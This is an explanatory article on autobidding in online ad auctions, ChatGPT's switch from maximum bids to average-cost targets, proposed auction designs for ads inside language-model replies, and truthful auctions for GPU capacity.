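- Target cost per click (target CPC) is the average price an advertiser wants to pay for a click.
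- Target cost per action (target CPA) is the average it wants to pay for a conversion, such as a purchase or a sign-up.
- Target return on ad spend (target ROAS) is the sales revenue it wants for each dollar of advertising.

OpenAI introduced target CPC and target CPA. Suppose a shop sets a target CPA of 40 dollars, the average it wants to pay per purchase. When a suitable conversation comes up, a prediction model estimates that 5 in 100 people who click on the shop's ad will buy something. At the target price, a click is worth 40 × 0.05 = 2 dollars. The autobidder multiplies this by, say, 1.5 and bids 3 dollars. It uses the same multiplier in every auction, so a click that is twice as likely to lead to a purchase gets twice the bid. The autobidder raises the multiplier if purchases have cost less than 40 dollars on average so far, and lowers it if they have cost more.

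This is the standard design in the research literature. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues at Google, 2024) surveys that literature. OpenAI describes its software only in outline. For conversion campaigns, the system considers how likely a user is to click and then to buy, and the figure the advertiser sets controls how hard the campaign competes.

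A target does not limit what any single click costs, and the software may also miss the target on average. Search Engine Journal reports an example from OpenAI in which a campaign spends 400 dollars on 10 purchases, or 40 dollars each. If the advertiser sets a target of 20 dollars, the system may not find purchases at that cost, and part of the budget may go unspent.

### What a value maximiser buys

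A value maximiser wants as many clicks, conversions or sales as possible within a budget or an average-cost target. Let vⱼ be the number of clicks or conversions it expects from winning auction j, and pⱼ the price. Let xⱼ be 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. With a target T and a budget B, its problem is to

maximise Σ xⱼvⱼ

subject to Σ xⱼpⱼ ≤ T · Σ xⱼvⱼ and Σ xⱼpⱼ ≤ B.

For target ROAS, vⱼ is the expected revenue and T is 1 divided by the target. Payments appear only in the constraints. A profit maximiser that values each click at w would instead maximise Σ xⱼ(w·vⱼ − pⱼ).

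Suppose two clicks are for sale in separate second-price auctions, where the highest rival bids are 1 and 6 dollars. A profit maximiser that values a click at 4 dollars bids 4 in both. It wins the first click for 1 dollar and loses the second, which would cost 6. A value maximiser with a target average cost of 4 dollars per click wants both, because together they cost 7 dollars, an average of 3.50. It therefore bids more than 6 in each auction.

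If the rival in the second auction bid its true value, the click went to an advertiser that values it at 4 instead of one that values it at 6. The two clicks are then worth 8 in total, when they could have been worth 10, even though both auctions used a rule that is truthful and efficient for profit maximisers.

The value maximiser needs only one multiplier to choose the best set of clicks. In a second-price auction its bid does not affect the price it would pay, so it should buy the clicks with the lowest price per unit of value first. If it bids k·vⱼ in every auction, it wins exactly the clicks whose price per unit of value, pⱼ/vⱼ, is below k.

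Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta (2019), in *Autobidding with Constraints*, derive the right k. Leave the budget aside for a moment, and let α be the value the bidder would gain if it could exceed its target by one dollar in total. Winning auction j adds vⱼ and uses up pⱼ − T·vⱼ dollars of the room the target allows. The purchase is worthwhile if vⱼ is more than α(pⱼ − T·vⱼ), which is the same as

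pⱼ < (T + 1/α)·vⱼ.

The right-hand side is the best bid, and it always exceeds the target price T·vⱼ. If the budget also binds, the best bid becomes vⱼ(1 + αT)/(α + β), where β is the value of one more dollar of budget. This bid can be lower than the target price.

The paper proves that this formula is optimal, except in a few auctions at the margin, if and only if the auction is truthful for profit maximisers. Truthful rules are therefore still useful when no bidder wants profit, because they let the software ignore rivals' bids once it has found the right multiplier.

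### How much welfare can autobidding lose?

When everyone uses an autobidder, each multiplier affects the prices that the others pay. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta prove that an equilibrium exists under some technical assumptions, and that its liquid welfare is at least half of the best possible. Liquid welfare is the most that the advertisers would have paid in total for what they got. An advertiser with a target would have paid at most T times its conversions or its budget, whichever is smaller.

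When advertisers have targets but no budgets, a short proof shows that the best possible allocation is worth at most twice the equilibrium. The proof splits the clicks in the best allocation into two groups, each worth no more than the whole equilibrium. The first group is the clicks that go to the same advertiser in both, which are part of the equilibrium's value. The second is the clicks that a different advertiser wins in equilibrium. For each of these, the winner pays at least what the advertiser in the best allocation bid. That bid is at least the advertiser's target price, so the payment is at least what the click would have been worth to that advertiser. The second group is therefore worth no more than total payments, which are no more than the equilibrium is worth because every advertiser stays within its target.

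An example from the same paper, here with round numbers, comes close to this limit. At their target prices, advertiser A values one click at 11 dollars and another at 90, while B values the first at 100 and the second at nothing. The best allocation gives B the first click and A the second, for a total welfare of 190. But suppose A bids 11 times its value for each click, which makes its bid for the first 121, and B bids 100. A wins the first click for 100 and the second for nothing, which is within the 101 its target allows it to spend on the two. B cannot win the first click back without paying 121 for a click it values at 100. This is an equilibrium with a welfare of 101, or 53% of the best.

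Later work extends the guarantee of one half to pages with several ad positions under VCG. *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (2026) proves the same guarantee for auctions of sponsored products under both VCG and GSP, and shows that neither rule can guarantee more. The GSP result depends on the definition of equilibrium. Aggarwal and colleagues report in their survey that GSP has no guarantee if the definition only requires that no advertiser would do better by bidding its plain values.

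Real autobidders may not reach an equilibrium. The survey describes a model in which two autobidders can settle on different outcomes depending on their starting multipliers, and three can cycle forever. But for some bidding algorithms, researchers have proved that welfare is at least half of the best possible even if the bids never settle. A platform would also struggle to calculate a good equilibrium and steer autobidders towards it, because finding any equilibrium is computationally hard. *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (2026) studies the problem of getting close to the best one.

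### Do first-price auctions do better?

In a first-price auction, an autobidder cannot use savings on one click to overpay for another, provided that it uses the same multiplier for all its bids. If it bids k·vⱼ in every auction, it pays an average of k per unit of value, so k cannot exceed its target. In the example with rival bids of 1 and 6, the value maximiser bids 4 in both auctions and the rival keeps the second click. According to the survey, welfare is then as high as possible, as long as advertisers have targets and no budgets.

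But an autobidder has no reason to keep to one multiplier in a first-price auction. It can bid just over 1 for the first click and just over 6 for the second, which again gives it both at an average of about 3.50. *Efficiency of the First-Price Auction in the Autobidding World* (2022) proves that once value maximisers can vary their multipliers, even randomly, the guarantee drops to exactly one half, the same as for second-price auctions. If some bidders are profit maximisers, it drops to about 46%.

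Budgets can lower the guarantee. *Efficiency of Non-Truthful Auctions in Auto-bidding with Budget Constraints* (2023) examines first-price auctions in which bidders have both targets and budgets. According to the survey, the guarantee can be as low as 1/n with n bidders, but it returns to one half if no bidder values a single ad opportunity at more than their whole budget.

First-price and second-price auctions may even lead to the same allocation and payments. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth, 2023) finds this in a model where two advertisers compete for a very large number of very small ad opportunities, if only the reasonable equilibria are considered.

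### Should an advertiser state its true target?

So far the targets have been taken as given, but only the advertiser knows its true target. An advertiser that cares about profit should not enter its value per click as its target. If it values a click at 4 dollars and sets a target of 4, it wins both clicks in the example for 7 dollars and makes 8 − 7 = 1 dollar. With a target of 3, it wins only the first click and makes 3 dollars. To find a good target, it has to know something about its rivals' bids, which it would not need to know if it entered a maximum bid in a second-price auction.

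Alimohammadi and colleagues show that even a genuine value maximiser may do better by misreporting its target or budget. In their model, advertisers first report their budgets or targets, and the autobidders then reach an equilibrium. In their main example, two advertisers, A with a budget of 20 and B with a budget of 49, compete for four searches in second-price auctions.

| Search | Value to A | Value to B |
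|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 |
| 3 | 30 | 25 |
| 4 | 20 | 100 |

If A reports its budget honestly, the autobidders can settle on multipliers of 0.7 for A and 0.91 for B. A wins searches 1 and 2 for 19.11, and B wins the other two for 35. Neither can afford to raise its multiplier far enough to win another search. A gets a value of 42.1.

Suppose A now reports a budget of only 10. The autobidders can then settle on multipliers of 1 and about 0.22. A wins the first three searches for 10 and ends up with 72.1. B wins only search 4, for 20, because winning search 3 as well would cost it 50. A pays about half as much as before and receives far more.

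The smaller stated budget helps A because it rules out the first equilibrium. To win search 3 in that equilibrium, B has to bid so high that the first two searches cost A at least 13.70, which is more than A's autobidder can pay with a stated budget of 10.

The lie may not help A, however. The paper claims that A wins the first three searches in every equilibrium after the lie, but its numbers allow other equilibria. In one, with multipliers of 0.54 and 1.1, B wins three searches for 48.60 and A wins only search 1. The outcome in which A wins three searches is also an equilibrium when A is honest. The example therefore shows only that honesty can turn out worse than a lie.

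The paper also proves a broader result about auctions that are truthful for profit maximisers, treat bidders alike and pick the same winner when all bids rise in proportion. In any such auction, value maximisers sometimes gain by misreporting, even if the rule involves some randomness. They can also gain by misreporting in first-price auctions, unless autobidders have to use a single multiplier. With that restriction, a lower target only lowers an advertiser's bids and loses it clicks. But a single multiplier is not the best way to bid in a first-price auction, so advertisers might get around the restriction by splitting a campaign into several with different targets.

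The paper also gives conditions under which two advertisers do best by being honest. Both must value the same searches highly, so that they compete hard for all of them. This suggests that advertisers are least tempted to lie in crowded markets.

Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, object that the test is too strict, since it requires the worst outcome of honesty to be as good as the best outcome of any lie. They compare worst with worst and best with best, and prove that in a second-price auction an advertiser does not gain by understating its cost target on either comparison. (They leave out overstated targets, since these could make the advertiser exceed its true one.)

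For the worst case, the paper's proof starts from the worst equilibrium when the advertiser reports honestly and constructs an equilibrium when it lies, in which it wins only some of the clicks it won before. This is reassuring for a cautious advertiser, but the constructed equilibrium relies on winners bidding infinite amounts, which doesn't raise the price they pay in a second-price auction but is unlikely in practice. The paper proves the result only for two advertisers when autobidders have to use one multiplier, and it does not cover budgets.

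### Boosts, reserves and randomisation

Researchers have proposed several changes to the auction that would raise the welfare guarantee. One is a boost, a bonus proportional to an advertiser's value that the platform adds to the advertiser's bid when it ranks the bidders. If the bonus is twice the value, then in the example with rival bids of 1 and 6, the value maximiser gets a bonus of 8 for the second click and its rival gets 12. To win that click, the value maximiser has to bid more than 6 + 12 − 8 = 10, and would pay 10. Even with the first click free, it would pay an average of 5 per click, which is above its target, so the rival keeps the second click.

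A reserve price makes the bargains smaller. In the earlier example, A got a click worth 90 for nothing, which let it pay 100 for a click worth 11. If the platform sets a reserve at 80% of A's value, the first click costs 72. Both clicks together would then cost 172, but A's target allows it to spend only 101, so A gives up the second click, which B values more.

Randomisation sometimes lets the second-highest bidder win when the top two bids are close. It needs no estimate of anyone's value, but it helps much less. The table converts the survey's bounds into shares of the best possible welfare.

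| Auction | Conditions | Guaranteed share |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price or VCG | One multiplier per bidder | 50% |
| First-price | One multiplier per bidder, no budgets | 100% |
| First-price | Free choice of bids, no budgets | 50% |
| VCG with boosts of twice the value | Platform knows values exactly | 75% |
| VCG with reserves or boosts | Platform's estimates are at least 80% of true values | 83% |
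| VCG with reserves and boosts | Same estimates | 90% |
| Randomised, truthful for profit maximisers | Two bidders | About 53% |
| Randomised first-price | Two bidders | About 56% |

These figures come from worst-case proofs, not live auctions, so they do not show how much welfare a platform would gain. Platforms also have only part of the information they need to set boosts and reserves. A platform can predict conversions from its own data, but it learns what a conversion is worth from the advertiser's stated target. If it bases boosts on that target, the advertiser has another reason to misstate it.

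*Incentive Mechanism Design for ROI-constrained Auto-bidding* (2020) treats the bidding software and the auction as a single mechanism, and requires that stating the true cost target be a dominant strategy. This applies the definition of truthfulness to the number the advertiser actually enters.

*Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions* (2024) keeps the first-price auction and changes only the bidding software. Its algorithm bids for an advertiser that maximises profit and reports how much a click or conversion is worth to it. Over T auctions, the advertiser can gain at most on the order of √T by misreporting this value, so the gain per auction shrinks towards zero as T grows. The auction is still not truthful, but an advertiser that is honest with its autobidder loses little. The guarantee does not extend to advertisers that maximise value subject to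 a cost target.

### ChatGPT from caps to targets

OpenAI moved to average-cost targets in steps. In July 2026 it changed fixed daily budgets to seven-day averages, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Manager Budget Changes, New Features, API & Ad Formats* (2026). By August, automatic bidding was the default for eligible new ad groups. PPC Land's *ChatGPT Ads makes automated bidding the default in new ad groups* notes that this option had no cost target, so the budget was the only limit. The November targets added a limit on average cost and removed the limit on individual bids.

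The same number can now lead to different purchases, depending on whether OpenAI treats it as a maximum bid or an average target. Suppose ChatGPT charges second prices, though OpenAI no longer states this clearly, and an advertiser faces a rival bid of $1 for one click and $6 for another. With a maximum bid of $4, it buys only the first click, for $1. With an average target of $4, it buys both for $7, because the average is $3.50 even though the second click costs $6. This difference affects advertisers who buy through other companies' software. Search Engine Journal reports that from 18 November, if that software creates a campaign and sends a maximum bid through the old data field, OpenAI treats the number as an average target.

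OpenAI advises advertisers to base their targets on what they have recently paid. This works well in the example, since an advertiser that has paid $1 a click would set a target of $1 and still buy only the first click. Copying its old maximum bid into the new field would be a mistake.

Once the caps are gone, OpenAI will set the bids in these campaigns as well as run the auction. Other companies can help advertisers with budgets and bidding, but OpenAI's system alone decides which ads appear. It also reports the results to advertisers. In May, Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S* reported that OpenAI planned to let third parties measure the results but did not yet have partners to do so.

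The platform has an interest in how the software bids. The survey shows that when every advertiser spends up to its target or budget, the platform's revenue equals liquid welfare, so it collects the most that advertisers have said they would pay. An advertiser with a target of 4 dollars per click that gets two clicks for 7 dollars would still meet its target at 8. If the advertiser checks only its average cost per click, it cannot tell whether the extra dollar came from stronger competition or from the way the platform set the bids.

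Platforms reply that targets match what advertisers want. Many advertisers think in terms of sales and average costs, and the survey notes that they can struggle to put a money value on a click. It also cites evidence that some online ad buyers behave as if they had to earn a minimum return on their spending. In an email that Search Engine Roundtable reproduces, OpenAI presents the change as a convenience because advertisers no longer have to manage individual bids. Microsoft, which has also dropped maximum bids for many new campaigns with targets, argues that such caps can interfere with its bidding software.

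Alimohammadi and colleagues cite work by Mehta and Perlroth showing that even an advertiser who wants profit may prefer to give its autobidder a target if it fears that the auctioneer will change the rules after seeing the bids.

The platforms' argument is strongest for a marketing department whose management has told it to get as many sales as possible at an advertising cost of 40 dollars each. It is weaker for a business that earns 40 dollars on each sale before advertising, because spending up to a target of 40 would leave it no profit. Such a business needs a lower target, and the best one changes with its rivals' bids.

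## Can an auction decide what a language model writes?

In the auctions described so far, the advertiser writes the ad and the platform sells a place to show it. A language model could instead write the ad or work a brand into its answer to a user's question, and researchers have been designing auctions for this since 2023. These designs are proposals. OpenAI takes a simpler approach with ChatGPT and says it keeps ads out of the answers.

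### Why generated text strains the ad auction

A search engine can estimate how many clicks each position on its results page will get, but a generated reply has no fixed positions. A brand might get a paragraph, a place in a list or half a sentence.

There are also far too many possible replies for an advertiser to report a value for each. A model that chooses from 50,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) can write about 10⁴⁷⁰ different texts of 100 tokens. VCG would also require the platform to find the best of these texts, and it loses its guarantee of truthfulness if the platform chooses one that is merely good. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) rules VCG out for this reason.

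An advertiser's value also depends on the reply's exact wording, because a single "not" can turn a recommendation into a warning. All the advertisers get the same reply, so it is more like the public goods that Clarke studied than an item for sale. A bidder that stays out of an ordinary auction has a utility of zero, but an airline that stays out of this one may be harmed by a reply that recommends its rival.

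### Bidding on the next word

A language model writes one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one at random, adds it to the text and repeats. Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, propose an auction at each of these steps. Every advertiser has its own language model, which the platform can query, and reports a single number as its bid. The platform then mixes the models' probabilities in proportion to the bids:

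q(t) = Σ bᵢpᵢ(t) / Σ bᵢ,

where pᵢ(t) is the probability that advertiser i's model gives to token t.

Suppose an ad so far reads "Your Hawaiian holiday starts with", and an airline bids 3 cents against a hotel's 1 cent.

| Next word | Airline's model | Hotel's model | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| flights | 60% | 20% | 50% |
| rooms | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| sunshine | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The payment rule adapts the critical price. The platform draws a random number between 0 and 100 and writes "flights" if it is below 50, "rooms" if it is between 50 and 70, and "sunshine" if it is higher. If the airline had bid nothing, the border between "flights" and "rooms" would have been at 20 instead of 50. If the draw is 10, the word is "flights" either way and the airline pays nothing. If the draw is 40, the word is "flights" only because of the airline's bid. A bid of 1 cent would have moved the border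 to 40, so the airline pays 1 cent. If the draw is 60, the word is "rooms" and the airline pays nothing.

On average, an advertiser that bids b pays

z(b) = ∫₀ᵇ [d(s) − d(b)] ds,

where d(s) is the distance between the mixture and the advertiser's own distribution when it bids s. (The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The paper prints the two distances in the opposite order, which would make the payment negative.) For the airline, d(s) is 0.4/(1 + s), and the average payment comes to 0.4 × ln 4 − 0.3, or about 0.25 cents for this word.

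The rule works only if the mixture is monotone, meaning that a higher bid always gives the advertiser a distribution it likes at least as much. Dütting and colleagues assume only that an advertiser prefers one distribution to another if every token's probability is at least as close to the one in the advertiser's own model, and on the same side of it. If its model gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, the advertiser prefers 70/30 to 80/20, but the assumption doesn't rank 80/20 against 50/50. The paper shows that two modest requirements lead to monotone mixing. The first is that an advertiser pays more exactly when it gets a better distribution. The second is that if one bid gets a better distribution than another against some rival bids, it never gets a worse one against other rival bids.

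The mixture in the table is monotone, but averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, which is closer to how developers train models on human feedback, is not. If two advertisers' models give three words probabilities of 50/40/10 and 50/10/40, averaging the logarithms with equal bids gives the first word a probability of 56%, although both models give it 50%.

None of this makes the auction fully truthful, because advertisers never report what a text is worth to them. The second-price proof does apply to a single word if we also assume that the airline gains a fixed amount whenever its bid replaces a less suitable word with a more suitable one. The airline then does best to bid that amount. But advertisers don't buy advertising by the word. Soumalias and colleagues describe an advertiser that pays for every word of "For the cheapest flights to Hawaii, book via" and then loses the auction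 for the brand name. The advertiser's payment also grows with the length of the text.

The auction also relies on the platform knowing the advertisers' true models. The airline in the example can gain by misreporting its model, although Dütting and colleagues consider it implausible that an advertiser could do so usefully. If the airline submits a model that gives "flights" 70%, "rooms" 0% and "sunshine" 30%, and still bids 3 cents, the mixture becomes 57.5/12.5/30, much closer to its real distribution of 60/10/30. It pays about 0.32 cents on average. To get the same mixture with its true model, it would have to bid 15 cents and would pay about 0.73 cents.

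Dütting and colleagues demonstrated the auction on a modified version of Google's Bard, using different prompts to stand in for different advertisers' models. In one example, a fictitious airline and a fictitious resort both advertised Hawaii. As the airline's share of the bids fell, the ads promoted first the airline alone, then both brands (at shares from 75% down to 40%), and then the resort alone. In another, with two competing hotels called "Gamma Hotel" and "Beta Resort", the ads named a nonexistent "Gamma Resort" when the bids were equal and a nonexistent "Beta Hotel" when they were nearly equal. Dütting and colleagues expect further training to fix this. Several of the airline and resort ads also offered discounts or prices that were not in the prompts, such as a week's stay for 1,000 dollars, which a real resort might have to honour. The demonstration did not measure clicks or readers'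 reactions.

### Choosing among finished replies

Soumalias and colleagues avoid half-finished sentences by auctioning whole replies. In their mechanism, MOSAIC, the platform first generates a list of candidate replies, perhaps 20. Each advertiser then reports what each candidate is worth to it, or lets the platform work this out from the advertiser's own model. The platform draws the final reply at random, giving candidate y a probability proportional to

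exp(total reported value of y / τ) × π_ref(y)/π_gen(y).

π_ref(y) is the probability that the reference model, which writes for the user alone, would produce y, and π_gen(y) is the same probability for the model that generated the candidates. The reference model rarely mentions brands, so the platform generates candidates with a prompt that asks for the advertisers by name. The ratio π_ref(y)/π_gen(y), called an importance weight, corrects for this by lowering the probability of replies that the prompt made too common.

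The number τ sets the balance between advertisers and users. The higher τ is, the closer the reply stays to what the reference model would have written; when τ is low, the advertisers' values dominate. As the list of candidates grows, the probabilities approach those that maximise the advertisers' total value minus τ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

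For payments, the paper uses a 1987 theorem by Rochet, which extends Myerson's monotonicity condition to participants who report many numbers. From the paper's formula for an advertiser's utility, the average payment works out as

τ × Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₋ᵢ(y)],

where π(y) is the candidate's final probability and π₋ᵢ(y) is what it would have been if i had reported zero for everything. An advertiser therefore pays for how far its report shifts the choice of reply.

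Suppose there are two candidate replies. One recommends the airline, and the airline values that recommendation at 1 dollar. Without the airline's report, the platform would choose that reply 10% of the time. Let τ be 1 dollar.

| Airline's report | Chance of the recommendation | Average payment | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 (true) | 23% | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 45% | 0.41 | 0.04 |

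The airline does best by reporting its true values, as would any other participant. It wants the probabilities that maximise its average value minus the payment. Multiplying each π₋ᵢ(y) by exp(the airline's true value/τ) and rescaling gives those probabilities, and the mechanism does this when the airline is honest. The payment is what VCG would charge for a choice among the listed replies if the platform's penalty for straying from the reference model counted as another participant's value. Honesty is therefore best even if the list omits the best possible reply.

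The theorem depends on the list of candidate replies being fixed. Each advertiser supplies a short description of itself for the prompt that generates the candidates. The paper calls for these descriptions to be factual and easy to verify, because the theorem covers the values an advertiser reports for a given list, not what it does to get itself onto the list. An advertiser that values every candidate at zero or more cannot lose on average by taking part, but one that dislikes some candidates can if its rivals' values make those replies likely.

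The experiments used 50 user queries, each with two made-up advertisers, and ran each query 25 times on a small open model, Llama 2. Four candidates generated by prompting for the brands scored better on the platform's objective than 20 from the reference model, and 20 generated with the brand prompt came close to the paper's estimate of the best possible score. The extra computing was equivalent to about five ordinary queries. Without the brand prompt, generating more candidates did not raise the advertisers' rewards.

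These rewards were ratios of model probabilities, not money, and usefulness to the user was measured by closeness to the reference model, without asking users. In the paper's showcase example, a user wants to know how to learn an instrument online, and the reply recommends two advertisers, MusicMastery and InstaTune. InstaTune is described as selling musical instruments and learning aids, but the reply lists "apps, software, and games" and leaves out the instruments. The part of the reply printed in the paper doesn't label either firm as a sponsor.

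### Selling a paragraph or a share of a summary

Two other designs take the ads as given and have each advertiser submit a single number. *Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Hajiaghayi, Lahaie and colleagues, 2024) builds on a common chatbot technique, in which the system looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. The paper's design retrieves ads in a similar way. An auction for a segment of the answer, such as a paragraph, decides which ad goes into the prompt, and the model writes the segment around it.

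Since only one number describes each advertiser, Myerson's theorem gives a truthful price whenever a higher bid makes retrieval more likely. Suppose the airline bids 3 dollars for a mention and the hotel bids 1, and the platform retrieves each ad with a probability proportional to its bid. The airline appears 75% of the time. The formula from the first section sets its average payment at ln 4 − 0.75, or 0.64 dollars, which is 0.85 for each appearance. This is truthful if a mention is worth the same to the airline however the model phrases it, but a model that rewrites an ad to fit a paragraph may change that value. The theory is also simpler because, as Soumalias and colleagues point out, advertisers in this design can misreport only their bids, not the texts of their ads.

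*Auctions with LLM Summaries* (Dubey, Feng and colleagues, 2024) addresses this rewriting step. It considers a platform that merges several ads into one summary, shown alongside the ordinary results. Advertisers submit bids and care about clicks. An auction assigns each ad a level of prominence, and a language model then writes the summary to match.

With suitable payments, the auction is truthful if both steps are monotone, meaning that a higher bid never reduces an ad's prominence and more prominence never reduces the ad's expected clicks from the finished summary. The platform can guarantee the first condition by choosing its auction rule. The second depends on the language model, so the platform can test it but not prove it. If the model makes an ad more prominent by adding excessive praise that puts readers off, an advertiser could get more clicks by bidding less. Dubey and colleagues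 note that a non-monotone auction and a non-monotone model could in theory cancel each other out, but they consider this impractical.

Running the auction before the model writes saves computation because the model has to write only one reply, but the platform has to guess which ads will suit that reply. *LERA* (2026) keeps this order, but after a quick search narrows down the ads, a language model estimates how relevant each remaining one is. The paper also criticises an approach that requires resource-intensive training, since it may adapt poorly when the stock of ads changes often. Other recent proposals tie the auction more closely to the model. *LLM-Auction* (2025) is a design for ads that the model generates as part of its reply, and *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) moves the auction to the model's internal units.

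### How ChatGPT selects its ads

On 21 October 2026, OpenAI engineers Ritendra Datta and Karthik Gopalratnam published a post about the system behind ChatGPT's ads. According to Search Engine Journal, a language model that OpenAI calls the orchestrator reads the conversation and writes one or more search queries. The ad system uses the queries to retrieve ads, then filters and scores the ads and enters the best ones in an auction that picks the winner and sets the price. If a user asks about a two-day trip to Yosemite and then about a shoe brand's new products, the query might be "shoes appropriate for hiking trip". Often there may be no suitable ad, which the post calls "an ordinary, successful outcome".

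*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that the orchestrator runs separately from the model that writes the answer, and that the ad appears below the answer. Because of this separation, the user still gets an answer on time if the ad system is slow or fails, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). OpenAI's staff told AdExchanger in interviews that the orchestrator first assesses whether an ad would be useful to the user and only then what it is worth to the advertiser. Asad Awan, who leads product and engineering for the ads, described the pricing as "very similar" to a second-price auction.

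This design removes most of the difficulties that generated text creates for auction theory. The advertiser has written the ad, it appears in a known place, and one number can describe what a click is worth. The language model instead decides which conversations an advertiser competes for. Advertisers can suggest topics, which OpenAI calls "context hints", but these don't guarantee that an ad will appear in any particular conversation. Advertisers also can't see the queries, and Vijaye Raji, an OpenAI executive, told Adweek that they should not expect to. They can therefore judge what an average click is worth only from overall results. Even a truthful price would not stop them from writing flattering hints.

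OpenAI says that ads do not affect ChatGPT's answers, and outsiders have little evidence to check this against. *How ChatGPT serves ads. Here's the full attribution loop*, an outside analysis of ChatGPT's network traffic, found that ads arrive in the same stream as the answer, as separate data objects. This fits OpenAI's description of the system, but an answer could still favour an advertiser even if it is delivered separately from the ad.

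Researchers could run a better test by putting the same questions to ChatGPT accounts with and without ads, many times because the answers vary, and comparing how often each brand comes up. This is possible because users of the free version can turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*. But the test would miss any bias that training had built into the model for everyone. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* raises this concern, asking how users could trust a model trained to earn advertising revenue to put accuracy before profit.

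### Inside the answer or below it?

The best argument for integration is that a model can combine offers that would otherwise appear in separate ads. Dütting and colleagues give the example of a sentence advertising both a flight to Hawaii and a resort there, which may serve both firms and the traveller better than two ads side by side. Advertisers may also know useful facts that are missing from the model, such as a new route. Soumalias and colleagues cite work by Bergemann and others on when a mechanism can get advertisers to reveal such information honestly, though that work does not cover how to implement one in practice.

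MOSAIC also represents the conflict between users and advertisers with a single number, τ. A platform that needs more revenue can lower τ without users seeing the change. They would see a recommendation from an assistant they had asked for advice, whereas they could ignore a separate ad below the answer. Soumalias and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that generated text can influence consumers. That influence is why advertisers would pay for such a recommendation, and also why it should be labeled.

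There is little evidence on how much either arrangement harms trust. In March 2026, OpenAI called the early results of its pilot "encouraging", but it was judging its own product, and the pilot's ads were separate from the answers. Anthropic mocked ads within answers in Super Bowl commercials for its chatbot Claude, in which a trainer and a therapist interrupt their advice to sell something. AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third* reports that Claude's daily downloads rose from about 63,000 in January to a peak of about 225,000 in mid-February. Dislike of ads in answers may explain some of that rise, but a Super Bowl commercial brings in customers whatever it is about.

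Users may not notice that ads and replies come from separate systems. ChatGPT's first ads had a box and a dark background. By 20 October 2026 both were gone, and the ads looked more like ordinary replies, according to AdExchanger's *So Begins ChatGPT’s Endless Ad Iterations; YouTube Affiliates With AliExpress*. In September, OpenAI also introduced Sponsored Agents, described in AdExchanger's *OpenAI Says Sponsored Chats Are The Future*. A user who clicks on an ad can chat with an agent that answers from material the brand has chosen. The model then writes on the advertiser's behalf, but only after the user has chosen to talk to the brand.

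For now, the case for separation is stronger. It lets a platform use payment rules with well-understood properties, and users don't have to wonder who paid for a sentence. It also keeps much of what integration offers. Dütting and colleagues had in mind a space reserved for commercial content, and Dubey and colleagues had in mind a summary made up only of ads. A platform could run either auction inside a clearly labelled box below the answer, where one sentence could still advertise both the flight and the resort. The platform would first have to stop the model from inventing discounts and mixing up the brands.

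## Can computing capacity be sold by truthful auction?

A GPU-hour is easier to auction than a sentence in a chatbot's answer because it is a standard product and its value to one customer does not depend on who the other customers are. But jobs need different numbers of machines and arrive at different times, and the same users keep returning, all of which makes truthful pricing harder. Theorists have found truthful rules for parts of the problem, and a few organisations have auctioned computing time to real users since the 1960s. Most capacity is still sold at list prices or allocated by quota.

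### Truthful prices for an imperfect scheduler

VCG needs the allocation with the highest total value. When each job needs a particular set of machines, finding that allocation is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every large case. Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham point out in *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions* that this is true even if every bidder wants only one set of machines. VCG also has to solve the problem again for each winner, leaving out that winner's bid, to calculate what they owe.

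Schedulers therefore take shortcuts. A greedy scheduler ranks jobs by value per machine, works down the list, and accepts every job that still fits.

Suppose two GPUs are for sale. A needs both and values them at 10 dollars together, while B needs one and values it at 6. B offers 6 per GPU and A offers 5, so the greedy rule gives B one GPU and leaves the other idle, because A needs both. The VCG formula charges B for the loss it causes A, which is 10 dollars because A would have won both GPUs without B. B therefore pays 10 dollars for a GPU it values at 6. If B bids 4 instead, it ranks below A, loses and pays nothing, which leaves it 4 dollars better off than if it had bid honestly.

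*Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2011) explains where the proof fails. Under VCG payments, a bidder's utility rises and falls with the total value of the outcome, so an honest bidder relies on the algorithm to find the highest total. If the algorithm misses it, a bidder can gain by lying in a way that leads the algorithm to a better outcome. B's low bid does this by raising the total value from 6 to 10.

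Lehmann and colleagues keep the greedy rule and change the payment. B would have lost with any bid below 5, so it pays its critical price of 5. It gains 1 dollar by bidding honestly and has no reason to lie. The greedy rule is monotone, because a higher bid only moves a job up the list, so the first section's argument for critical prices applies. Bidders here also report which machines they need, and the paper shows that a job cannot gain by asking for more than it uses, because a larger request ranks lower for the same bid and its critical price is at least as high.

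With this repair, the outcome is still worth 6 instead of 10. A different ranking can help. Lehmann and colleagues also consider dividing each bid by the square root of the number of machines. A's score is then 10/√2, or 7.07, which beats B's 6. A wins and pays the lowest bid that would have kept it ahead, 6 × √2.

| Ranking | Payment rule | Winner | Payment | Winner's utility | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
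| Highest total value | VCG | A | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Value per GPU | VCG formula | B | 10 | −4 | 6 |
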